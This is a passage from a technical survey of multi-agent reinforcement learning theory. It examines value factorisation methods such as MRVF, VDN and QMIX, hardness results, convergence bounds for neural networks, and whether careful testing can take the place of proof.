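Tao and colleagues do not try to make the best joint action the only stable point. Their method, multi-round value factorisation (MRVF), keeps a monotone mixing network and improves the team's choice in rounds. An unrestricted network $\hat{Q}$ estimates the joint values. The first round fits the monotone network to them as usual. If the previous round chose $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$, each later round fits it to

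$$\max\big(\hat{Q}(\mathbf{a}) - \hat{Q}(\bar{\mathbf{a}}),\; 0\big).$$

Every joint action that is no better than the previous choice now has a target of zero. In the version of the 3-by-3 game with rewards of 8, 3 and 5 for matching actions, the team may choose (C,C) in the first round. In the second round, the target is 3 for (A,A) and zero for everything else, which a monotone function can represent. The penalties for mismatches around (A,A) no longer count against it. The team would find nothing better in a third round, so it stops and plays (A,A).

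Tao and colleagues prove that a joint action with the lowest target cannot be stable if the fit is exact and exploration is rare enough. They also assume that exploration picks whole joint actions at random, instead of letting each agent deviate separately. If every round improves on the last, the team reaches the best joint action after finitely many rounds.

MRVF did best on tasks with heavy penalties for failed coordination. In random one-shot games with three agents and five actions, it always found the best joint action, while QMIX earned almost the smallest positive reward. With five agents and eight actions, only eight of the 32,768 joint actions earn a positive reward, and MRVF often missed the best one. In the hunting task, it outperformed the other methods at a penalty of 5, where MAPPO also did poorly. A version that repeated the rounds without setting inferior targets to zero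 did worse on both kinds of task, so extra rounds alone don't explain the gain.

On StarCraft, MRVF matched or exceeded the best result on more maps than any other method, but its lead over QMIX was often small. On SMACv2, the two had similar win rates. About 20% of MRVF's StarCraft decisions came from the second round, compared with nearly half in the hunting task at the highest penalty. Tao and colleagues attribute the small gain over a single round to the extra information that agents receive.

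The method's main drawback is its need for that information. After each round, every agent has to learn what its teammates chose, and the team must compare joint values to decide when to stop. Tao and colleagues describe this as a form of communication. MRVF therefore gives up the strictly separate execution that QMIX's constraint was designed to allow, so its comparison with QMIX is not quite fair. It also needs more computation because it reevaluates the mixing network and the joint network in every round.

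### An experiment that would separate the effects

Hu, Cui and colleagues changed the constraint, the learning target and the exploration method. A fair test would train all eight combinations on the same maps, with equal numbers of samples and equal tuning effort. The two missing combinations matter most: an unconstrained network with the new target but ordinary exploration, and one with the exploration bonus but the ordinary target. If the new target alone makes the unconstrained network work, the problem was probably the unreliable maximum in the ordinary target. If only the bonus does, better data are the likelier explanation. The new target combines two changes, using recorded next actions and averaging over several steps, so a full study would also test these separately.

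The researchers should also measure consistency directly. In a battle with five agents and twelve actions each, a computer can check all 248,832 joint actions at selected moments and count how often the agents' separate choices together have the highest team value. Win rates alone can't show whether training has replaced the constraint, because a team may play well even if its agents' values often disagree with the team's.

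A small experiment could test the instability claim. Researchers could start a free network at an exact but inconsistent fit of the 3-by-3 game, disturb its weights slightly, and train it with nearly greedy exploration. The theorem predicts that the network will move away from this fit and learn to play (A,A), while the calculation above predicts that it will settle at a nearby exact fit and keep choosing poor actions.

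## Whether the proofs apply to the networks in use

Many of the proofs in earlier sections assume unlimited data, exact fits or agents that observe everything. Such assumptions are typical of theory in this field, partly because the general problem is provably intractable, so guarantees are possible only for easier versions of it.

### What the hardness results rule out

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that it is NEXP-complete to decide whether any joint policy earns a team of two or more agents at least a given reward in a fixed number of steps. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. For an NP-complete problem, the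 same conclusion would depend on the unproven conjecture that P and NP are different.

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of histories. If an agent can make one of two observations at each step, it may face 1,023 histories over ten steps. With two actions available each time, it has $2^{1023}$ possible policies, or about $10^{308}$. A lone agent can shorten the search by replacing its history with a probability for each hidden state. Teammates have different histories, so they have no such summary in common.

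When tasks have no time limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every task whether some policy earns more than a given amount of reward. This is true even for a single agent with a partial view of its environment, and therefore for teams.

*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) presents a method that gets within any chosen distance of the optimum in a Dec-POMDP, using finite time and memory. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they conclude that no algorithm can achieve strong guarantees in this setting. Discounting makes the 2014 result possible. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 917 adds less than 0.01 to a return that can reach 100, so a planner can ignore it. The number of policies for 917 steps is finite, but far too large to search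 in practice.

Both are worst-case results, so they show that every fast algorithm must fail on some tasks, but not that it must fail on StarCraft. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) identifies several easier classes among tasks in which the agents' combined observations reveal the state. If no agent affects how another's state develops or what another sees, the problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. If the team also has a single goal state and every action costs the same, a polynomial-time algorithm exists. Goal-oriented tasks in general are still NEXP-complete.

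A particular test can be even easier. On several StarCraft maps, as described earlier, a fixed list of actions wins most battles, and one can search for such a list without considering histories.

Most of the proofs below avoid the hardness results by assuming that each agent sees the full state or needs only its own part of it. With full observation, the team faces an ordinary single-agent problem with a very large number of actions. These proofs therefore address the size of the joint action space but not hidden information.

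### Value decomposition with deep networks

Dou, Kuba and Yang (2022), in *Understanding Value Decomposition Algorithms in Deep Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that VDN converges with deep networks in what they call decomposable games. In these games, the reward and the transition probabilities are both sums with one term per agent:

$$R(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i R_i(s_i,a_i), \qquad P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i F_i(s' \mid s_i,a_i),$$

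where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s own part of the state.

The second condition is much stricter than it looks, because it amounts to requiring that chance pick at most one agent at each step and that the next state of the whole team depend only on that agent. Even two robots moving in separate rooms violate it. If each can go left or right, the probability that both end up on the left is 1 when both go left and 0 otherwise, and no sum with one term per robot takes these values.

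Dou and colleagues show that decomposable games are the only ones in which a round of Q-learning turns every value function into a sum. VDN only needs a round to turn sums into sums, because its value functions are sums to begin with. This holds for the two robots if the reward is also a sum. The convergence proof seems to use only this weaker property, so it probably covers more games than the decomposable ones.

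Even in this wider class, an agent's best action depends only on its own part of the state, so the agents never have to adjust to one another. The class therefore excludes the large box in Box Pushing. Dou and colleagues concede that decomposable games may be rare, but suggest that they approximate real tasks as a straight line approximates a curve. They cite VDN's practical success as support, but VDN may also succeed because it collects its own data, so its success is weak evidence that the tasks are nearly decomposable.

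The theorem concerns fitted Q-iteration, the series of exact fits that Wang and colleagues also study. With $n$ agents, $K$ rounds and $m$ fresh samples per round, the gap between the optimal values and those of the learned policy is at most about

$$\frac{\phi\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(n + \sqrt{|A|\,n\log n}\Big)\,m^{-(1-\alpha)/2} \;+\; \frac{4\gamma^{K+1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}R_{\max},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms of $m$. Here $|A|$ is the number of actions per agent and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. The second term shrinks quickly with more rounds. The first depends on $\alpha$, which is close to 1 when the target functions have many inputs and little smoothness. For a function of ten inputs with only the lowest whole degree of smoothness, the error falls as $m^{-1/12}$, so halving it takes 4,096 times as much data.

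The coverage factor $\phi$ makes the formula grow exponentially with the number of agents, although the formula's explicit dependence on that number looks moderate. The factor measures how well the training data cover the situations that any sequence of policies could produce. There are $|A|^n$ joint actions, so at least one makes up no more than $1/|A|^n$ of any dataset. The policies compared include one that always plays that joint action, so $\phi$ is at least $\sqrt{|A|^n}$, which is about 499 for five agents with twelve actions each and 248,832 for ten.

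The networks in the theorem differ from practical ones too. They may have many layers, but most of their weights must be zero, and the number of nonzero weights grows more slowly than the number of samples. Each round must also find the network with the smallest possible error, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

A second theorem does not require the game to be decomposable and assumes only that its optimal value function is a sum. However, the discount factor must be below $1/(4n^2)$. For five agents, that is 0.01, so a reward one step away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. Practical systems typically use 0.99. The bound also depends on the number of joint actions, and reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{2d+4}$ samples, where $d$ is the length of each agent's state description. Each Marine's network receives 55 numbers, so halving the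 error would take $2^{114}$, or about $2 \times 10^{34}$, times as much data.

### What theories of very wide networks assume

The second theorem by Dou and colleagues uses networks with one very wide hidden layer. Width matters there only because a wider network can come closer to the target function. The theorem assumes that each round produces the best fit and doesn't describe how training would find it.

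Other analyses of wide networks do describe training by gradient descent. They usually rely on the fact that, with a common way of scaling the weights, each weight in a wide network has to move very little. In a layer of a million units, a change of about a thousandth in each weight can be enough to fit the data. The network then behaves almost like its linear approximation around the random starting weights $\theta_0$:

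$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)$ never changes, so training only changes the weights on a fixed set of random features. With a fixed target, the squared error has no local minima worse than the global minimum, and gradient descent reaches the lowest error this approximation allows.

The linear approximation makes a proof possible by assuming that the hidden units hardly change during training. The theory can therefore describe how a network uses its random features but not how it learns new ones, which is what many people most want to understand. A feature is a pattern that a hidden unit responds to, such as "a teammate is about to die", and training can create such a unit in a practical network. QMIX's agents have a recurrent layer of only 64 units, far too few for this approximation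 to be accurate. Some analyses scale the weights differently so that features do change, but convergence is then harder to prove.

### A form of PPO that reaches the global optimum

The guarantees described earlier show only that policy gradients reach Nash equilibria, which can be far from the best result. In *Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023) prove that a version of PPO approaches the best joint policy.

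The agents choose in a fixed order, and each sees the full state and the choices of those before it. Let $Q^{1:i}(s, a_1,\dots,a_i)$ be the team's expected return if the first $i$ agents take these actions now and the rest follow their current policies. In each round, agent $i$ makes actions with a high estimate $\hat{Q}^{1:i}$ more likely:

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}) \;\propto\; \pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})\, \exp\!\big(\hat{Q}^{1:i}/\beta\big),$$

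where a large $\beta$ keeps the steps small.

Choosing in order helps because, as with the multi-agent transformer, the second agent can learn a separate response to each choice by the first. Suppose two agents receive a reward of 100 if both play A, 1 if both play B and 0 otherwise, and each plays B 99.5% of the time. The first agent then earns 0.5 on average from A and 0.995 from B. Agents with separate policies would therefore move further towards B, while agents that choose in order can still learn to play A.

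If every update is ideal, the average gap to the optimum after $K$ rounds is at most on the order of

$$\frac{nB}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log |A|}{K}},$$

where $B$ is the largest value the critic can output. Reducing this bound tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds. For five agents with twelve actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and values up to 100, it is larger than the highest possible return until about 620,000 rounds have passed, even if the hidden constant is only 1.

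The policies in the proof are log-linear: the designer supplies fixed features of the state and actions, and training adjusts only the weight on each feature. With these policies, every local minimum of the squared error is a global minimum, so Zhao and colleagues can use ordinary stochastic gradient descent for the policy update and prove that it works. The proof does not cover the critic's training. It assumes an estimate of $Q^{1:i}$ with limited error, and any error that does not shrink leaves a gap that more rounds cannot close.

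Zhao and colleagues write that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the number of agents. This result requires a coverage condition, because the bound multiplies the errors by a factor that compares the optimal policy with the current one. The agents start by choosing actions at random, so if the optimal policy always picks a single joint action, that factor is again at least $\sqrt{|A|^n}$ in the first round. It may fall as the team improves, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

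The analysis also covers a version with a linear critic designed to underestimate uncertain values. This version needs a simulator that can be started from randomly drawn states and run with any joint action. Such a simulator is available for many test tasks but not for most physical robots.

In a simulation of a small two-player game, independent policy gradients had great difficulty escaping a stationary point, while the new algorithm did not. The comparison supports updating in sequence, but it is little evidence about IPPO and MAPPO. Zhao and colleagues note that neither has a convergence guarantee, and the new theorem does not provide one. MAPPO's agents do not see one another's current actions, its networks learn their own features, and it clips its updates, whereas the proof requires a penalty on them.

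### Transformers and the number of agents

*Relational Reasoning via Set Transformers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) analyses a network that people use for teams. A set transformer applies attention across all agents and averages the results, so its output doesn't depend on their order. The theory covers teams of fully interchangeable agents learning from a fixed dataset of independent samples.

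One of the theorems compares architectures directly, which is rare in this field. It compares attention with a simpler design that also respects symmetry. The simpler design passes each agent's description through the same small network, adds up the outputs, and feeds the total to a second small network. Zhang and colleagues prove that if both networks have one hidden layer, this design needs a width that grows exponentially with the length $d$ of each agent's description to express some attention functions. Attention can therefore express relations that the simpler design can express only with very wide networks, but the theorem doesn't show that the values of any real team task contain such relations.

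The other theorems concern how much data a team needs. The first method learns a value function and chooses the policy with the best pessimistic estimate, meaning the lowest value that is still consistent with the data. With $m$ samples and a transformer of width $w$ and depth $L$, its gap to the best policy is at most on the order of

$$\frac{V_{\max}\sqrt{C}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{m}}\,\sqrt{wL^2d^2\log(\cdot) + \log \mathcal{N}(\Pi)},$$

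plus a term for what the transformer can't represent. $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $C$ measures how well the data cover the best policy's behaviour, and $\mathcal{N}(\Pi)$ counts how many clearly different policies the method chooses among.

The number of agents does not appear in this formula, and Zhang and colleagues say that the bound is independent of it, mainly because a transformer applies the same weights to every agent, so a larger team adds no weights to learn. But $\mathcal{N}(\Pi)$ can depend on team size. If all agents share one policy, the effects of a small change in that policy add up across the team, so a larger team needs a finer grid of shared policies to approximate the joint policies equally well. For a policy with a fixed number of weights, this typically adds a term proportional to $\log n$. The largest return may also grow with the team if each member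 contributes to the reward.

The second method learns to predict the next state and plans with those predictions. Its bound grows with $\sqrt{\log n}$, so going from ten agents to a thousand multiplies it by less than 1.8.

A bound that grows slowly can still be large. For a modest transformer with two layers of width 64 and 60 numbers per agent, with a discount factor of 0.99 and perfect coverage, the first bound exceeds $V_{\max}$ until the dataset has more than nine billion samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The absolute numbers are far too pessimistic, so the useful part of the result is how the required number of samples changes with team size.

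Zhang and colleagues need the data to cover only the best policy, a much weaker condition than covering every policy. A recording of skilled play can satisfy it. But the method must also search over all policies, and for each one over all transformers consistent with the data. The theorem assumes a solution to this search problem, which no known training procedure is guaranteed to find.

### Using what the designer knows about interactions

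In many engineering tasks, the designer knows which agents affect each other. *Finite-Sample Analysis For Decentralized Batch Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning With Networked Agents* (2018) gave early error bounds for agents that communicate over a changing network, with extra terms for the errors from decentralised computation. Two works from 2025 use this structure of interactions more directly.

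Zamboni, Brunetti and Restelli (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Offline Reinforcement Learning and the Role of Information*, let each agent see the states of selected neighbours and learn its own value function from recorded data. Their bound has separate terms for the errors in predicting rewards and next states from this partial view. It multiplies both terms by $\gamma^{K-1}$, so they approach zero as the number of rounds $K$ grows.

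This can't be right. Suppose an agent earns its team a reward of 1 for naming the result of a coin toss that only its teammate sees. If the teammate doesn't share the result, the agent will be right half the time, however long it trains. The last step of the proof treats an error that recurs in every round as if it occurred only in the first. Once this is corrected, the bound keeps a fixed penalty for missing information, as one would expect. The bound's coverage factor is again at least $\sqrt{|A|^n}$.

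In a separate lemma, Zamboni and colleagues relate the fitting error to the mutual information between the learning target and the states an agent doesn't see, given the states it does see. If the unseen states add no information about the target, the designer can leave them out. The researchers tested the method on a simulated factory with 20 agents that route products to one another, using 1,000 recorded episodes of random behaviour. Sharing more information improved production times up to a point, then worsened them. Sharing only whether a neighbour was busy sped up learning without hurting the result. The value functions were collections of decision trees, so the experiment did not test the method with neural networks.

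In *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Syed and Bai (2025) find the smallest set of agents that an agent must know about to estimate its own part of the team's return exactly. They do this by tracing backwards from each future reward through three graphs, which record who affects whose state, who observes whom, and who affects whose reward. Restricting each agent's critic to this set also reduces the noise in the policy gradient compared with a fully central critic.

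In one of Syed and Bai's examples, each controller in a building sees and tries to regulate the temperature of its own zone, while heat passes through the walls. For a row of rooms, the exact set grows by one room in each direction for each remaining step, so over a long horizon it contains the whole row. Exact decomposition therefore saves most when influence runs in one direction or the team splits into unconnected groups. For dense cases, Syed and Bai truncate the set, and in their larger experiments learning was faster with the truncated set than with the exact one. They state that their framework is too general to give convergence guarantees or bounds on the amount of data needed.

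### Guarantees and working systems compared

The table compares the main guarantees with QMIX and MAPPO as people usually run them. It includes the exact trust-region method of Kuba and colleagues, in which agents update in turn.

| | What each agent sees | Data | Optimiser | Network | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, IGM functions | Enough to infer the full state | Every joint action, unlimited | Exact best fit | Unrestricted table | None | Optimal |
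| Dou and colleagues, decomposable games | Its own state, which is enough | Fresh samples covering every policy | Exact best fit | Deep, mostly zero weights | None | Near-optimal |
| Dou and colleagues, other games | Its own state, which is enough | Fresh samples covering every joint action | Exact best fit | One very wide hidden layer | None | Near-optimal if $\gamma < 1/(4n^2)$ |
| Zhao and colleagues | Full state and earlier agents' actions | Current policy, covering the best one | Gradient descent, with a critic assumed accurate | Fixed features | None | Near-optimal |
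| Zhang and colleagues | Full state of the whole team | Fixed, covering the best policy | Exact search | Transformer with bounded weights | None | Near-optimal |
| Kuba and colleagues, exact version | Full state | Exact advantages | Exact maximum | Unrestricted table | None | Nash equilibrium |
| QMIX in use | Part of the state | Its own recent play | Small gradient steps | 64 recurrent units, 32 mixing units | Yes | No guarantee |
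| MAPPO in use | Part of the state | Its own latest play | Clipped gradient steps | Policy network and critic | Often | No guarantee |

No guarantee matches a working system in every column, and none matches in the memory column. The optimiser column has almost no matches either. Only Zhao and colleagues analyse the gradient steps themselves, which they can do because their features are fixed.

A theorem can still be informative when its assumptions fail. For example, the calculation that explains why VDN's values diverge on uniform data also predicted the behaviour of trained networks. But experiments have to confirm this for each result, and nobody has run them for the neural bounds in this section.

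### Four guarantees that are missing

**Convergence of QMIX as trained.** Dou and colleagues describe QMIX but prove results only for sums. Wang and colleagues prove theorems for sums and for the full class of IGM functions. QMIX's monotone functions lie between these two classes, and neither approach extends to them easily. The best monotone fit has no simple formula like the one for sums, and a monotone function can't match every target exactly, so a round of fitting may increase the largest error. A complete theorem would also have to allow for small gradient steps and a replay buffer whose contents change with the policy. *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (2022) instead presents three theorems on how value-decomposition algorithms fall short of the optimum.

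**Recurrent agents with a partial view.** The hardness results rule out any efficient method that is guaranteed to be optimal on all tasks where agents have a partial view. A useful theorem would have to define a class of tasks in which a short memory is enough and show that training finds weights that store the right information. The easier classes described above are a possible starting point, but the results for them concern planning with a known model, not learning with networks.

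In very small games, one can calculate which equilibrium training selects. In the two-agent permutation game of Fu and colleagues, the agents must pick different numbers. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the first and second agent pick 1, the expected reward is $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. When both agents follow the exact gradient of this reward, the difference $p - q$ keeps its sign and grows, so an agent that starts out even slightly more likely than the other to pick 1 ends up always picking it. Both equilibria earn the same reward in this game, but in the Penalty Game the selection determines whether the team earns 2 or 1. For deep networks on longer tasks, nobody can yet calculate which starting weights lead to which outcome.

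For a one-shot game with known rewards, the best fit gives a decomposition's exact error before training, as it did for the Dispersion Game. In longer tasks, the targets depend on the values learned so far, and the true values are unknown. The bounds by Dou and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues contain a term for what the network can't represent, but give no way to calculate it for a new task. The mutual-information lemma comes closest to providing one, since a designer could estimate the mutual information from recorded data. However, the lemma applies to one round's target at a time, and such estimates become unreliable when observations are long.

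### Whether careful testing can take the place of proof

Dou and colleagues argue that value decomposition needs theoretical understanding because even QMIX fails completely on some simple problems. A practitioner could reply that such failures show up in testing, which requires fewer assumptions than any theorem above. If a trained team loses 10 of 1,000 randomly drawn battles, ordinary statistics give 95% confidence that its true loss rate is below 2%. This holds for any architecture, with or without memory, whether or not training converged. The convergence bounds would give no information about such a team, because their values exceed the largest possible return.

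The practitioner has the better argument about whether to use a finished system, as long as the system will face the same kind of situations as in the test. Rare failures are harder to rule out. Showing with the same confidence that a team fails less than once in a million attempts takes about three million attempts without a failure, which may be feasible in a simulator but not with a fleet of robots. The calculation also no longer applies when the team gets a new partner, a new member or a new kind of opponent.

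Testing is less helpful to someone choosing a design. A poor score may reflect the settings more than the architecture, as the two tuned versions of QMIX showed, and trying every combination for every new task takes a lot of computation. Theory could narrow the choice, and so far exact calculations for small games have done this better than general convergence theorems. For instance, the calculation for the two-agent hunting task shows that QMIX needs more exploration than usual. A designer can do such a calculation in an afternoon, before training anything.
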